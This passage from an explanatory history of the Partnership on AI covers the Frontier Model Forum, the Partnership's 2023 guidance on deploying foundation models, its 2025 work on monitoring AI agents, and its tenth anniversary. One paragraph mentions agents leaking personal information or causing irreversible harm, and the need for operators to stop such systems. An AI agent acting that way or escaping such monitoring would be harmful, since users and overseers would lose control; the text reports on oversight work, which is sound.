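In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most capable AI models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already belonged to the Partnership, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had been one of its first outside directors. The companies set up a new body rather than asking the Partnership to do this work, and they limited membership to companies that build such models. That October, they and philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, more than the Partnership had expected to receive from all sources in 2019.

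A separate body made practical sense because companies that discover how to get dangerous information out of a model may want to warn one another before anyone else learns of it. The Partnership had about a hundred members, including news organisations and campaign groups, so it was a poor place for such warnings. A less flattering explanation, which may also be true, is that the companies wanted to discuss safety without civil-society groups that could criticise them or vote on the board.

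The Forum is weak evidence about the motives of the Partnership's founders in 2016, when Anthropic did not exist and no company had a model like those of 2023. But when leading companies decided to cooperate closely on the safety of their most powerful systems, they did not use the Partnership as their main venue. The Forum's creation also weakens the idea that companies chose near-term ethics as a convenient alternative to regulation, because a voluntary body for advanced AI could serve the same purpose, and they were willing to create one in 2023.

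The Partnership, like the Forum, worked on safety. Before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it published guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The guidance covers both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* lists Anthropic, Google, IBM, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among the contributors. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, hoped the guidance would become "a benchmark for AI safety".

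In this guidance the Partnership advised the companies on their own most important products. The guidance was still voluntary, but it covered models as general as those that worried long-term safety researchers, and it extended safety beyond hospitals and roads. That October the Partnership also set up a policy committee, under the headline *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*. In 2024 it followed up with work on the risks of open models, on who is responsible at each stage of a model's development and use, and on what the European Union could learn from the guidance, according to Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*.

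### Agents, and the tenth anniversary

By 2025 the Partnership had a team for "AI safety", a broader name than "safety-critical AI". The team worked mainly on AI agents, which take actions for a user instead of just producing text or images. The Partnership's September 2025 post *Agents of Change* describes plans for monitoring agents, supported by a small grant from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The team had published a framework for deciding when people most need to detect an agent's failures as they happen, and the Partnership was forming a steering committee on AI safety to extend this work. It had set up a similar committee for media six years earlier.

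Detecting failures in real time matters for long-term safety because operators may need to stop a capable system before it does something irreversible. But the Partnership's examples in the post were wrong restaurant bookings, leaks of personal information, and mistakes in healthcare and banking. As with the safety-critical pillar in 2017, the method could apply to much more powerful systems, but the stated concerns were near-term.

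The charter described uncertain and hostile environments as a short-term problem and AI that was more capable across many domains as a longer-term one. A later description of the safety programme, in Partnership on AI's *Our Work*, keeps the charter's phrases about short-term and longer-term questions, but it makes uncertain and hostile environments the longer-term problem and no longer mentions more capable AI. This may only be careless editing, but it removed the clearest statement that the Partnership was preparing for more advanced systems.

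Most of the organisations that worked on long-term safety stayed in the Partnership. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute among the partners. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed in 2024. Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, so a single founder's departure would probably have mattered less than in 2016.

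In October 2026, safety was one of seven areas in the research menu on the Partnership on AI's website, alongside areas such as labour, human connection and policy. That month, the Partnership announced eight new partners working on mental health and well-being. Its posts that spring were about union agreements, the workers and data behind AI systems, labels for AI-generated media, and risk management.

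For its tenth anniversary, the Partnership published a history of its work, *Progress Through Partnership*. The timeline includes the safety working group, the incident database, the publication norms, the 2023 guidance and the work on agents, but leaves out SafeLife. The history explains the founding as an effort to ensure that AI "advances positive outcomes for people and society", without mentioning the fears of superintelligence that were in the news at the time.

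The anniversary page also announces an annual report on whether organisations' promises about responsible AI are producing real results. This could answer some of the criticism that the Partnership's commitments changed little, if the report examines the companies that fund it. The page's summary of the strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 emphasises trust in how companies build and supply AI, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, but does not single out the control of more advanced AI.
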